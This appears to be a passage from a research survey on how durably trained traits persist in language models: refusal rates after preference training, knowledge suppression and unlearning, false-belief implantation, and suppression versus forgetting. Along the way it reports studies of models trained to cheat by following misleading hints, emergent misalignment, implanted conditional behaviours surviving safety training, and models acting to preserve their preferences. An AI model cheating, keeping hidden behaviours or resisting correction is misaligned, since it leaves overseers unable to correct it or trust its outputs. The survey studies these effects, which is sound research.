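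After instruction tuning, the copy trained on web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy trained on safety text refused 88.2%. Preference training for helpfulness then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy but by only 24.0 points in the safety-text copy.

This experiment tests whether training on related text beforehand makes a trait last, which is closer to the case of the weak chord features in the two-layer network. It doesn't quite test when a model acquires a trait, because both copies learned to refuse at the same stage and from the same examples.

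To find out whether the order of the reading mattered, Lu and colleagues gave two more copies the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. These are the percentage points of refusal that each lost in preference training, on three sets of harmful requests:

| Test set | Safety text last | Safety text first |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2.6 | 12.7 |
| BeaverTails | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| XSTest | 34.8 | 50.7 |

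The amount and variety of text were identical, so only the order can explain the difference. Training on another 500 million tokens of web text removed most or all of the protection. This doesn't necessarily contradict the music result, because Feng and colleagues compared training on music text during pretraining with training on it only afterwards, not early pretraining with late. Some of their music text presumably came late in pretraining, and that part could account for most of the effect they found.

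The learning rate of the preference training doesn't explain the gap between the web-text and safety-text copies either. Lowering the rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ reduced the losses in both copies, but a gap remained. In a check on one run of each, preference training moved the two copies' weights by almost exactly the same amount, so the gap didn't arise because the safety-text copy changed less.

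The gap also appeared when the researchers replaced preference training with reinforcement learning on the task of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies reached about 59% accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text copy and 6.1 points in the safety-text copy.

Protection depended a good deal on the content of the text. Mathematics and a differently filtered collection of web text gave none. Text about how AI models should behave gave little consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text did, so the model probably wasn't just copying phrases. Artificially generated educational text helped on some test sets, which is harder to explain.

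The effect shrank as the final stretch of text became smaller relative to what the model had already read. Safety text saved 9.1 points of refusal when it followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining, about 3.0 when it followed 504 billion, and about 0.5 when it followed 4 trillion, though the middle figure varied so much between runs that it could easily be zero. When the researchers kept the 49-billion-token starting point but cut the safety text from 500 million tokens to 5 million, almost no effect remained. So both the relative amount and the position of the text matter. For a large model, a comparable final stretch would have to be very long, but not impossibly long, since Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% of its pretraining.

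Keeping more refusals also didn't clearly make the models safer. The safety-text copy refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

### Making a subject harder to learn

Some developers want to release a model that knows little about, say, biological weapons and is hard to teach about them. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of the pretraining tokens. During pretraining, they also occasionally took a suppression step, which applied gradient ascent to some of the removed documents.

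They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model pretrained on everything. At about 1 billion parameters, a model whose pretraining had only left out the medical documents needed 0.10 million tokens. The model with suppression steps needed 2.09 million, or 20.36 times as many before rounding. Suppression therefore made the knowledge take much more training to add, but the amount was still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

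For comparison, they applied an unlearning method called RMU after pretraining, using as many medical tokens as the suppression steps had used. This raised the requirement only to 0.15 million tokens, which fits the finding that changes made during pretraining are more durable than those made afterwards. But RMU scrambles the model's internal activity on medical text, while the suppression steps used gradient ascent, so the two interventions differ in method as well as in training stage.

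Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began. The figures show how many times more fine-tuning each model needed than a model that had only missed the medical documents.

| Parameters | Start at 0% | Start at 20% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.05 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| 224 million | 4.07 | 6.11 | 6.78 |
| 521 million | 13.53 | Not reported | 16.01 |

Starting suppression later in pretraining generally worked modestly better. At 521 million parameters, the model with suppression from the start (0%) had about 85% of the resistance of the model that started late, and it lost less biology knowledge. Different starting points were not tested in larger models, so the figure of 20.36 comes from a model with suppression throughout pretraining. Each model was pretrained only once, so small differences in the table are unreliable.

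Runs that started suppression late took the same number of suppression steps as the others, but closer together. The ordinary learning rate falls during pretraining, and the late runs used a smaller multiple of it for their suppression steps. Their advantage therefore can't come from more steps or from larger ones overall.

The late starter's greater resistance could still come from stronger suppression near the end of training. To check this, the researchers trained a 113-million-parameter model with suppression steps spaced as closely as the late starter's, but from the beginning of pretraining. It didn't become as resistant. However, its suppression steps used 2.2 times the ordinary learning rate, compared with 3.8 times in the late starter, so the late starter was still suppressed more strongly in the final 40% of training. The effect may depend on how much ordinary training comes afterwards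 to undo it, as with the safety text that worked only when it came last.

### Does this contradict "earlier is more durable"?

The two experiments seem to conflict mostly because their measurements differ. In the music experiment, the final training was on chemistry, and nothing in it pushed directly against music. In the medical experiment, the final training was on medicine itself, and the researchers measured how quickly the model learned it. A trait could easily survive a lot of unrelated training and still change quickly under training aimed at changing it.

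"Earlier" can also refer to two comparisons: pretraining versus post-training, and the beginning of pretraining versus its later parts. In the first, the evidence mostly favours pretraining, for music, safety behaviour and the suppression of medical knowledge. In the second, safety text worked better last than first, medical suppression worked somewhat better with a late start, and the safest starting point under ordinary sampling was 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi cite Sam and colleagues as finding that an earlier start generally makes safety behaviour more robust, but the February 2026 version of Sam and colleagues' paper reports this clearly only for SafeBeam.

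A trait seems to last longer if the model was trained on related material before post-training began, without too much unrelated pretraining in between. Learning a trait earlier did not always make it last longer in these experiments.

The medical experiments also showed that a model's prediction error at the end of pretraining can be a poor guide to how durable the suppression is. Optimisers keep a running memory of past updates. Glarou and Jaggi normally gave the suppression steps their own memory, but in one test they made suppression and ordinary pretraining share it. In a 113-million-parameter model, the increase in medical prediction error at the end of pretraining was 10.99 with shared memory and 0.47 with separate memories. Yet the amount of fine-tuning needed to catch up was about the same, at 1.62 times the baseline with shared memory and 1.66 with separate memories. Nearly all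 of the extra error disappeared in the first few fine-tuning steps.

### Removing early and late knowledge on purpose

These experiments provide little evidence about how easily a developer can deliberately remove something the model already knows. Li and colleagues compared editing and unlearning methods on real-world facts that the models had learned in pretraining and on PISTOL, a dataset of invented sales and employment contracts that the models had learned by fine-tuning.

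The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B. Each figure is the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers, so a good method scores low on the facts to forget and high on the facts to keep. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss. Preference training here rewards the model for saying it doesn't know. WISE is an editing method that stores its changes in a separate set of weights.

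| Method | Pretrained facts: forget | Pretrained facts: keep | Fine-tuned facts: forget | Fine-tuned facts: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Preference training | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The best method depended on the set of facts. AlphaEdit removed the pretrained facts while keeping most of the others, but on the contracts it removed most of what it should have kept. Preference training was mediocre on the pretrained facts but was the most selective method in the table on the contracts. Gradient ascent removed everything in the pretrained set but was fairly selective on the contracts.

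Whether fine-tuned or pretrained knowledge was easier to remove cleanly depended on the method. Gradient ascent worked better on fine-tuned knowledge, and AlphaEdit on pretrained knowledge. The results for a second model, Mistral-7B, were less clear-cut. AlphaEdit again did badly on the contracts, with a retention score of only 0.12, but gradient difference was competitive with it on the pretrained facts, scoring 0.00 on those to forget and 0.52 on those to keep.

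The two sets differ in size and content as well as in the stage at which the models learned them. The researchers removed 40 facts from a set of 217 in one case and 20 from a set of 400 in the other. Real-world facts about authors and places have little in common, whereas invented contracts of the same type probably share much of their wording. Editing one contract could therefore affect the others, whichever stage of training they came from.

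## Traits installed on purpose compared with traits learned unintentionally

The real-world facts and invented contracts that Li and colleagues compared also differed in origin, because researchers deliberately installed only the contracts. Whether the contracts were easier to remove than the facts depended on the method, so the comparison doesn't show that traits installed on purpose are generally easier to change.

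Very few experiments test the contrast between design and training more directly. An ideal experiment would find a quirk that one model had acquired by accident, plant the same quirk in a similar model that lacked it, and correct both with the same training. No published experiment appears to do this. The closest one, from 2023, fine-tuned networks programmed by hand.

### Abilities compiled from a program

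Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of AI, that researchers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". This is true of most networks, but a software library called Tracr lets researchers specify what a network does as well. A programmer writes a short program using operations that a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) can carry out, and Tracr converts it directly into weights, so the network can do its task without any training.

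In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used Tracr to build a network that counts the a's in a string of letters. Its program marks every position that holds an a, counts the marked positions and outputs the total. The researchers then fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps to count b's instead.

The result depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At 0.001, the network got only 27% of the new counts right. At 0.01 and 0.1, it got at least 98% right and never gave the number of a's. The networks trained at those two rates gave nearly identical answers, but the one trained at 0.01 still attended to the a's internally. Retraining it to count a's, at a learning rate a hundred times smaller, quickly restored the ability, though how fully varied a lot with the data from the first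 round of fine-tuning. Small learning rates couldn't restore the ability in the network trained at 0.1.

For comparison, the researchers trained networks of about 3 million parameters in the ordinary way, on strings from an artificial grammar and five kinds of task, including counting letters. They fine-tuned these networks to count b's, then trained them to count a's again. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps if counting b's had been fairly common in pretraining, and in about 3,000 steps if only one counting example in a thousand had involved b's. A network that had originally learned to count b's but not a's needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count a's.

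Both kinds of ability could therefore disappear from a network's answers and come back quickly. But the experiment can't show which kind is harder to change, because the compiled network had one task and the trained networks had five. The researchers also used different optimisers for the two, since compiled weights are so sparse that the usual kind of optimiser tends to make training unstable.

The trained networks also provide a small test of whether exposure frequency matters. In pretraining, a's made up 99.9% of the counting examples for networks that rarely saw b's, and 50% for those that saw the most b's. Yet the networks with more practice counting a's lost that ability faster and regained it more slowly. Jain and colleagues think that when a network can already count b's, fine-tuning mostly strengthens that ability and leaves its ability to count a's alone. A network that can't count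 b's must adapt the abilities it already has. So how easily fine-tuning removes an old ability may depend on whether the model has already learned something similar to the new one.

Another compiled network finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading off the right one. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to find a letter of a different rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, training changed the reading step but left the sorting intact, and the network got 91.1% of answers right. At 0.001, training also damaged the sorting, and accuracy was 28.5%. At 0.1, accuracy reached 99.3%, but the original sorting step was gone. This bears on entrenchment because, even in a network designed by a person, training that disturbed one step could ruin another that depended on it.

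Jain and colleagues also tested a 91-million-parameter language model that wrote children's stories. They fine-tuned it in several ways to stop writing plot twists. Depending on the method, 12% to 69% of its stories still had one. After the fine-tuned models were trained for 30 steps on stories with twists, the share was 44% to 88%. A model with no twists in its earlier training data reached 31% after the same 30 steps.

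Later work on larger models has also found that behaviour can change without a matching change in the model's internals. Huang and colleagues' models kept traces of earlier training after later training had cancelled its visible effects. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) is closer to the compiled networks because it edited weights directly. It made five chat models stop refusing harmful requests or give shorter answers, then fine-tuned them on data that partly opposed those edits. Its main finding is that the original behaviour recovered even though fine-tuning didn't reverse the edits.

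### The same intention with different methods

A compiled ability differs from a learned one both in whether anyone intended it and in how it got into the weights. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) separates these two factors by installing the same false claims on purpose in three ways, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One claim is that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

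The first method states the claim in a system prompt. The second uses AlphaEdit to change selected weights. The third fine-tunes the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the claim as true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers then measured what they call "belief depth", which has three parts:

- Generality is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. They asked for code for a smart oven, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
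- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the claim under challenge. In one test they told the model that its training had included something false, and in another a second model argued against it for four turns.
- Internal representation is whether the claim looks like a true statement inside the network. They trained simple classifiers to separate true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity.

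AlphaEdit did worst, often installing one consequence of a claim without the others. Prompted models used the claims in their work but often gave them up when challenged. Models trained on the documents did well on generality and robustness for most claims. A document-trained Qwen model also kept the claims when given more room to reason before answering.

Slocum and colleagues used all three methods with the same intention, so intention can't explain the difference. Gradient descent can't fully explain it either, because the claims generalised less well when the researchers fine-tuned a model on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents. AlphaEdit was also at a disadvantage, because it works on single-sentence facts and the researchers had to break each detailed story into many of them.

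The document method's success also depended on how plausible the claim was. For the strictest internal test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model and looked for any single direction in its internal activity that separated the true claims from the false ones.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the strict test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS | No |
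| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Detection doesn't prove that the model "disbelieves" a claim. The synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the classifiers may have detected those words instead. But the obvious falsehoods also held up worst when the model was challenged, and in one case training had not fully replaced the original answer. A model trained to accept the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

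The last three kinds of claim all contradict facts learned in pretraining, but some of those facts were much easier to change than others. Knowing that a fact came from pretraining therefore wouldn't have helped predict how hard it would be to change. The plausibility of the false claim would have helped, but plausibility combines several properties. The true law of gravity appears in a great deal of text and supports much of the rest of physics, whereas a golfer's career decision has few consequences outside golf. The result fits the frequency hypothesis and the entrenchment argument about equally well.

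Fine-tuning can narrow the gap between the effects of prompting and training. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on documents about many invented facts, with each document's fact stated at the start in a special tag. On some tests, putting a new fact in the prompt then had nearly as much effect as training on documents about it, though it had less on others.

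Prompted and trained characters differ in a similar way. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters one of 11 characters, such as sarcastic, poetic or sycophantic. They described each character in about ten first-person statements. They then used preference training to favour answers from a larger model following those statements over the smaller model's usual answers. Finally, they fine-tuned the smaller model on 12,000 transcripts in which it described its own character or talked to itself in that character.

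The researchers tested how firmly the character held by adding instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then judged which character each answer matched. Models whose character came from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Trained models kept their character best on average. Steering, which adds a fixed signal to the model's internal activity as it runs, held up fairly well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen.

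In another test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer, and the trained model then responded to the prompt "Tell me more". A score of 1 means the classifier always recognised the intended character.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| With the self-written transcripts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The intended character was the same in both rows, and both methods used gradient descent, but one produced a more stable result. These tests challenge a model with text, so they don't measure how much fine-tuning it would take to remove the character. The experiment does show that fine-tuning can replace a character installed on purpose, because the models' developers had deliberately trained in the generic helpful manner that the new characters replaced.

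A model may not learn the trait its developers intend. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried to train a small Qwen model to put every final answer in a box, but used only mathematical examples. The model then boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. When each training answer also included a sentence saying that the model always boxes its answers, the figure rose to 94.5%. Using a sentence unrelated to boxes instead raised it from 10.3% to 62.5%, and they can't explain why.

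The chance of successfully planting a trait also varies with the training method. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers tried to plant biases in Llama 3.1 8B without changing its behaviour elsewhere. For racial bias, 14 of 18 attempts with preference training met their criteria, compared with 7 of 18 with supervised fine-tuning. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) used several methods to plant three harmless quirks, including a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Its main claim is that the method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret the resulting models. Results about quirks planted by one method may therefore not apply to quirks planted by another.

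### Planted and natural quirks

One recent experiment comes close to comparing a planted habit with a natural one, although that wasn't its purpose. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint in the prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a senior researcher at MIT had given the answer. Of the 2,000 training examples, 80% contained hints.

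The original models already followed such hints some of the time, presumably without anyone intending it. To measure this, the researchers took questions that a model answered correctly without a hint and counted how often the hint made it switch to the wrong answer. They then tried to correct the cheating models with several methods, using 1,000 questions that had misleading hints. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on sound reasoning and the right answer. Their own method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning that also trains the model to recover from partly written cheating answers.

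| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1% | 19.8% |
| After planting the habit | 70.3% | 71.9% |
| After supervised correction | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| After PEARL | 2.0% | 1.6% |

The corrections brought both models well below the original rates. If the natural habit had been much harder to remove than the planted one, the corrections should have stalled near those rates. This is some evidence that the natural habit wasn't especially resistant, at least to training aimed directly at it.

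This evidence is weak, however. The planted and natural habits were versions of the same behaviour, and planting may have strengthened whatever already produced it. If so, the model had only one habit to correct. He and colleagues also did not apply the corrections to the original models, which would take little effort and would show whether the natural habit alone needs more or fewer examples to correct.

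They also studied emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned on insecure code. The broad misbehaviour was a by-product of that training, though the researchers expected it. Supervised correction often wore off easily under further training, and PEARL's advantage was clearest for this broad misbehaviour. For the cheating planted in Qwen3-4B, however, supervised correction lasted longer than PEARL when the model was extensively retrained to cheat.

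The two traits differed in more than origin, so the comparison doesn't show that unplanned traits are harder to correct. The researchers could write examples aimed directly at the cheating because it had an obvious trigger, but they had to use general safety data for the broad misalignment, which had none. An unplanned habit with an obvious trigger, such as always apologising before giving bad news, would be just as easy to target.

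Deliberately trained traits can also be fragile. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a version of Qwen3-32B trained to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to reduce self-interested misbehaviour. Later fine-tuning on harmless data could erase the trained behaviour without harming the model's other abilities. The behaviour lasted better when the model had first trained on documents about the philosophy. This result agrees with the experiments on early exposure, but it comes from only one training run of each kind.

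Other deliberately trained traits have been hard to change. Some conditional behaviours that researchers implanted have survived safety training, and some models have acted to preserve preferences they acquired in training.

### What tends to accompany intention

Suppose one developer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 customer-service replies that begin "Great question!" because she wants it to sound cheerful. Another developer uses the same replies for their technical content and never notices the phrase. If they start from the same model and use the same settings and random seed, they will end up with the same weights. The habit will therefore be equally hard to remove from both models, even though only the first developer intended it.

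Knowing that developers intended a trait can help predict how hard it is to change only because intention affects how they train it. Varied examples, explanations and repeated reinforcement could make the trait last longer, while adding it late in training could make it easier to lose. These effects oppose each other, so there is no reason to expect intended traits to be generally harder or easier to change than unintended ones.

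The distinction between "grown" and "crafted" AI doesn't help much either, because a trained character is both. People write the statements that describe it, and gradient descent finds the weights. Compiled networks are the only clear cases here in which people specified both the mechanism and the behaviour, and fine-tuning could still change these networks.

Intention probably does matter, because a developer who planted a quirk knows what triggers it, has the examples that produced it, and can write new ones that show the opposite. With the goblins, OpenAI had to notice the habit and trace its source before it could correct the training. These extra steps make an unplanned trait slower to fix, even if the weights behind it are no harder to change.

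## Measurements of whether a changed trait is suppressed or removed

Developers usually check a correction by reading the model's answers, but the answers can change while the mechanism that produced the old ones remains. Krishnan and colleagues' models stopped answering questions about frequently mentioned people but still completed those people's biographies. One of Jain and colleagues' compiled networks counted b's correctly while still attending to the a's. To find out how long these old mechanisms last, researchers have to keep measuring both the answers and the internal activity as fine-tuning continues.

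### Deleting rules from an artificial grammar

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *KnowledgeSmith*, measured this in small transformers of 12.6 million parameters in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*. They used an invented grammar, so they knew exactly what the models could forget.

Each sequence in the grammar grows from a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of lower-level symbols, further rules replace each of those, and four rounds produce the 16 tokens given to the model. In the main version, each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol has six interchangeable rules, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to two different symbols, so a finished sequence determines which rules produced it.

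After a million steps of pretraining, the researchers deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. They then tracked the deleted rules in two ways:

- For the generation test, the model wrote new sequences and the researchers counted how often these used a deleted rule. The share started at one half.
- For the representation test, they took a sequence that used only the remaining rules and swapped one rule for a deleted synonym. They then compared the model's internal activity on the two versions, just before the last token. A score near 1 means that the model still treats the two rules as equivalent. Swapping in a different symbol altogether showed how low the score should be if it doesn't.

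Use of deleted rules soon fell to nearly zero at all four levels, but the representation score stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training.

The model also still used its representation of the deleted rules. When the early part of a sequence contained deleted rules but the last token depended on the remaining ones, the model predicted that token about as well as possible until the representation score began to fall. Until then, it could interpret rules that it hardly ever wrote. When a sequence started with deleted rules, the model continued it almost entirely with the remaining ones, so a developer who looked for the old behaviour by prompting would probably have thought it was gone.

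### Why the representation lasts longer

Luo and colleagues attribute the difference to how the weights move. With the Adam optimiser, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, η. After *t* steps, the weight has moved about η*t* if the steps all go in the same direction, but only about η√*t* if their directions are random, because most of the movement cancels out. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η in the first case and 1/η² in the second.

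They trained at three learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.0003, and found both patterns:

$$t_{\text{suppression}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta} \qquad\qquad t_{\text{forgetting}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

At a tenth of the learning rate, suppressing the trait should take ten times as many steps and losing its representation a hundred times as many, so lowering the learning rate widens the gap between the two. The compiled networks showed a similar dependence on the learning rate.

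On this account, training suppresses the old behaviour because the new data consistently push against it, while accumulated noise incidentally destroys the representation. To check this, the researchers changed the loss so that it no longer lowered the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules levelled off at a small value, but the representation decayed on the same schedule as before. Continuing to penalize an answer that the model no longer gives doesn't seem to speed up removal.

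Strong enough weight decay, which pulls all the weights towards zero, did make the model lose the representation sooner, and a strong enough pull towards the pretrained weights preserved it for the whole run. Neither made much difference to how quickly the model stopped using the deleted rules, so nobody could have told from the generated sequences which models had kept the old knowledge.

### Why higher-level rules took longer to suppress

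The model stopped using deleted rules at the bottom level first and at the top level last. The time to suppression was consistent with

$$t_\ell \propto m_{\text{keep}}^{\,\ell/2}$$

where ℓ is the level, counted from the bottom, and *m*_keep is the number of rules left for each symbol. With three rules left, suppression should take about 5.2 times as long at level 4 as at level 1.

The proposed reason is the "token-latent correlation", or how much a hidden symbol in the grammar reveals about a particular token. A bottom-level rule directly determines two neighbouring tokens, so deleting it greatly changes what the model should predict after the first one. A top-level rule affects the tokens only through three more rounds of choices, each of which dilutes its influence. Similarly, banning happy endings would change many words in a story slightly, whereas banning the spelling "colour" would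 change a few words a lot. The first training step is proportional to the change in the predicted probabilities, so it acts less strongly against a top-level rule.

The derivation is sound only for the bottom level (level 1), because it treats the network as a linear readout of features it already has. When Luo and colleagues trained a linearised version of the network, it matched the real one at level 1 but was slower at the higher levels. They say it is an open problem why the formula works at those levels.

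The model stopped using bottom-level rules sooner than top-level rules, even though an average bottom-level rule appeared eight times as often in pretraining. This difference in frequency arises because each sequence uses eight bottom-level rules and one top-level rule, and each level has the same number of rules. The result is evidence against a simple version of the claim that common traits are harder to change, at least for outputs. It isn't a clean test of frequency, because the fine-tuning data also contained eight times as many examples of the remaining bottom-level rules as of the remaining top-level rules. The representations at the three levels tested began to fade at similar times, so neither level nor frequency had an obvious effect on removal.

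### Forgetting French

To test whether the result holds for ordinary text, the researchers trained a 34-million-parameter model on passages that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone for 100,000 steps.

The model largely stopped writing French well before step 100. To measure whether it could still represent French, the researchers compared its internal activity on normal sentences with its activity on the same sentences with their tokens shuffled. The two patterns of activity should be similar if the model no longer represents the sentences' meaning. For French, they became much more similar only after about 100 steps. The model's ability to predict an English sentence from the French passage before it also lasted longer than its tendency to write French.

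Retraining on bilingual text tested removal more directly. The model recovered its French almost immediately when retraining began from step 100 of fine-tuning. When it began from step 1,000 or later, the model needed far more training, nearly as much as a model trained only on English. The English-only model is the right comparison because English and French share enough structure for it to learn French faster than a network with random weights. A comparison with the random network would have overstated how much French the fine-tuned model retained.

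French was therefore suppressed and then mostly removed within the first few per cent of the run, even though nobody was trying to remove it. The delay was much shorter than one might expect from the grammar, but the model was tiny and the researchers fine-tuned it on English only once. An English and Turkish model behaved similarly. The researchers also fine-tuned two Qwen coding models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, and found the same separation only "in limited cases".

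Slow relearning doesn't always mean that a trait was removed. In the grammar, the deleted rules began to take longer to relearn while their representations were still intact, because fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable and retraining had to reverse that suppression.

### Earlier evidence of surviving abilities

Earlier papers had found abilities that seem lost after fine-tuning or unlearning but that other prompts, or the model's internal activity, can reveal. Luo and colleagues cite several of these papers, including Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), and suggest that such models are in the period between the two timescales, when the behaviour has changed but the representation hasn't.

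Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked directly for what remained of a trait after training in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They found vectors in the weights of GPT2-medium that promote swear words and insults, then used preference training to make the model favour harmless continuations over toxic ones. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

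The toxic vectors had barely changed. Many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's activity so that it triggered these vectors less. When the researchers multiplied the weights that trigger seven of the vectors by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458 without further training.

Later work weakened this explanation. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested 256 toxic neurons in each of several models, using direct preference optimization (DPO), the same training method as Lee and colleagues. Setting these neurons' activity to its level after DPO reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. The toxic vectors survived in GPT2-medium, but most of the improvement probably came from changes elsewhere in the model.

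### Relapse after harmless fine-tuning

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured relapse in models they had corrected for a form of flattery. When a multiple-choice question comes with a hint such as "I believe the answer is B", models often choose B even when they would have answered correctly without the hint.

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. The researchers tested four versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. BCT trains the model on the answers it gave without the hint. ACT trains the model to keep its internal activity similar in both cases, and AttCT does the same for its attention patterns. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the hinted answer about as likely with the hint as without it.

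They then fine-tuned every model, including the uncorrected originals, on harmless instructions for 125 steps. This data wasn't aimed at the correction, just as the mathematics data wasn't aimed at the safety behaviour that weakened after training on it. The table shows how often a misleading hint made a model switch from a correct answer to the wrong one the hint suggested.

| Model | Before | After 125 steps | Improvement lost | Lost beyond the original model's rise |
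|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original | 49.0% | 58.9% | | |
| Gemma, BCT | 11.6% | 18.5% | 18.7% | −7.9% |
| Gemma, ACT | 24.1% | 33.0% | 35.5% | −4.4% |
| Gemma, AttCT | 25.7% | 36.3% | 45.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemma, RMCT | 9.1% | 19.9% | 26.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama, original | 55.5% | 69.9% | | |
| Llama, BCT | 35.0% | 49.2% | 66.6% | −7.1% |
| Llama, ACT | 23.6% | 43.4% | 61.9% | 16.2% |
| Llama, AttCT | 27.4% | 42.7% | 54.3% | 2.6% |
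| Llama, RMCT | 4.2% | 19.2% | 29.4% | 1.2% |

Let *c* be the corrected model's rate and *o* the original model's, with subscripts for the number of steps. The last two columns are then

$$\frac{c_{125}-c_0}{o_0-c_0} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{(c_{125}-c_0)-(o_{125}-o_0)}{o_0-c_0}$$

averaged over three training runs. Going by the first formula, the corrections wore off substantially, especially in Llama. But the original models also became easier to mislead, although they had no correction to lose. Gemma trained with BCT rose by 6.9 percentage points, for example, while the original Gemma rose by 9.9. Most of the apparent relapse could therefore be a general effect of the fine-tuning.

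After the subtraction, no method clearly relapsed. The largest value, 16.2% for ACT on Llama, was positive in all three runs, but its 95% interval runs from about −2% to 35%. Intervals this wide also don't show that the corrections last. Gupta and colleagues didn't plan the subtraction in advance, and they fine-tuned each original model only once. The harmless instructions also came from the same source file as some of BCT's training data, which may have helped BCT.

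How durable RMCT looks also depends on the scale. On Llama, RMCT's rate of following the hint rose by 15.0 points, almost the same as the original model's 14.4, but its odds of doing so rose nearly sixfold, compared with less than twofold for the original. As in the one-parameter model, a given change in log-odds produces a smaller change in percentage points when the behaviour is rare. RMCT therefore looks durable in percentage points, yet it had the largest rise in log-odds on both models. Percentage points are more useful for counting misled users, and log-odds for judging how much of the correction survived inside the model. The log-odds are also less certain, because the Llama figures come from only about 120 questions, so 4.2% is around five answers.

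The correction held up less well for kinds of hint that the models hadn't trained on. On Gemma, ACT lost about 42% of its improvement on these hints and AttCT lost about 50%, even after the subtraction. The initial improvements were small, which inflates the percentages.

Moving the hint could also bring the behaviour back without any more training. All the training hints came before the question. ACT and AttCT removed more than 90% of the harmful effect on both models when the hint was there, but less than 10% when it was at the end of the prompt. On Llama, with the hint at the end, BCT did slightly worse than the original model, while RMCT still removed 62% of the effect.

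To test whether the correction had removed the mechanism, the researchers used a set of attention heads already known to carry hints about the answer. They took questions on which a corrected model still followed the hint, and replaced the activity of these heads with their activity on the same question without the hint. This fixed 60% to 91% of the errors, compared with at most 12% for other heads in the same layers. The corrected model was therefore still using this mechanism when it made these errors. It is harder to tell whether the heads still carried the hint on questions that the correction had fixed.

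### What probes can miss

Many claims about suppression rely on probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a piece of information from a model's internal activity. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) tests the limits of probes in a network small enough to trace each feature by hand. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, lie along the same line in the compressed space but point in opposite directions.

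The researchers trained the network to stop reporting B. They scored it by how often it gave a higher output for a random input containing B than for one without B, so guessing scores 0.5. After suppression, the average over 100 networks was 0.505. Restoring a single number, the bias on B's output, to its earlier value raised the average to 0.815, which means that much of the information about B was still in the network.

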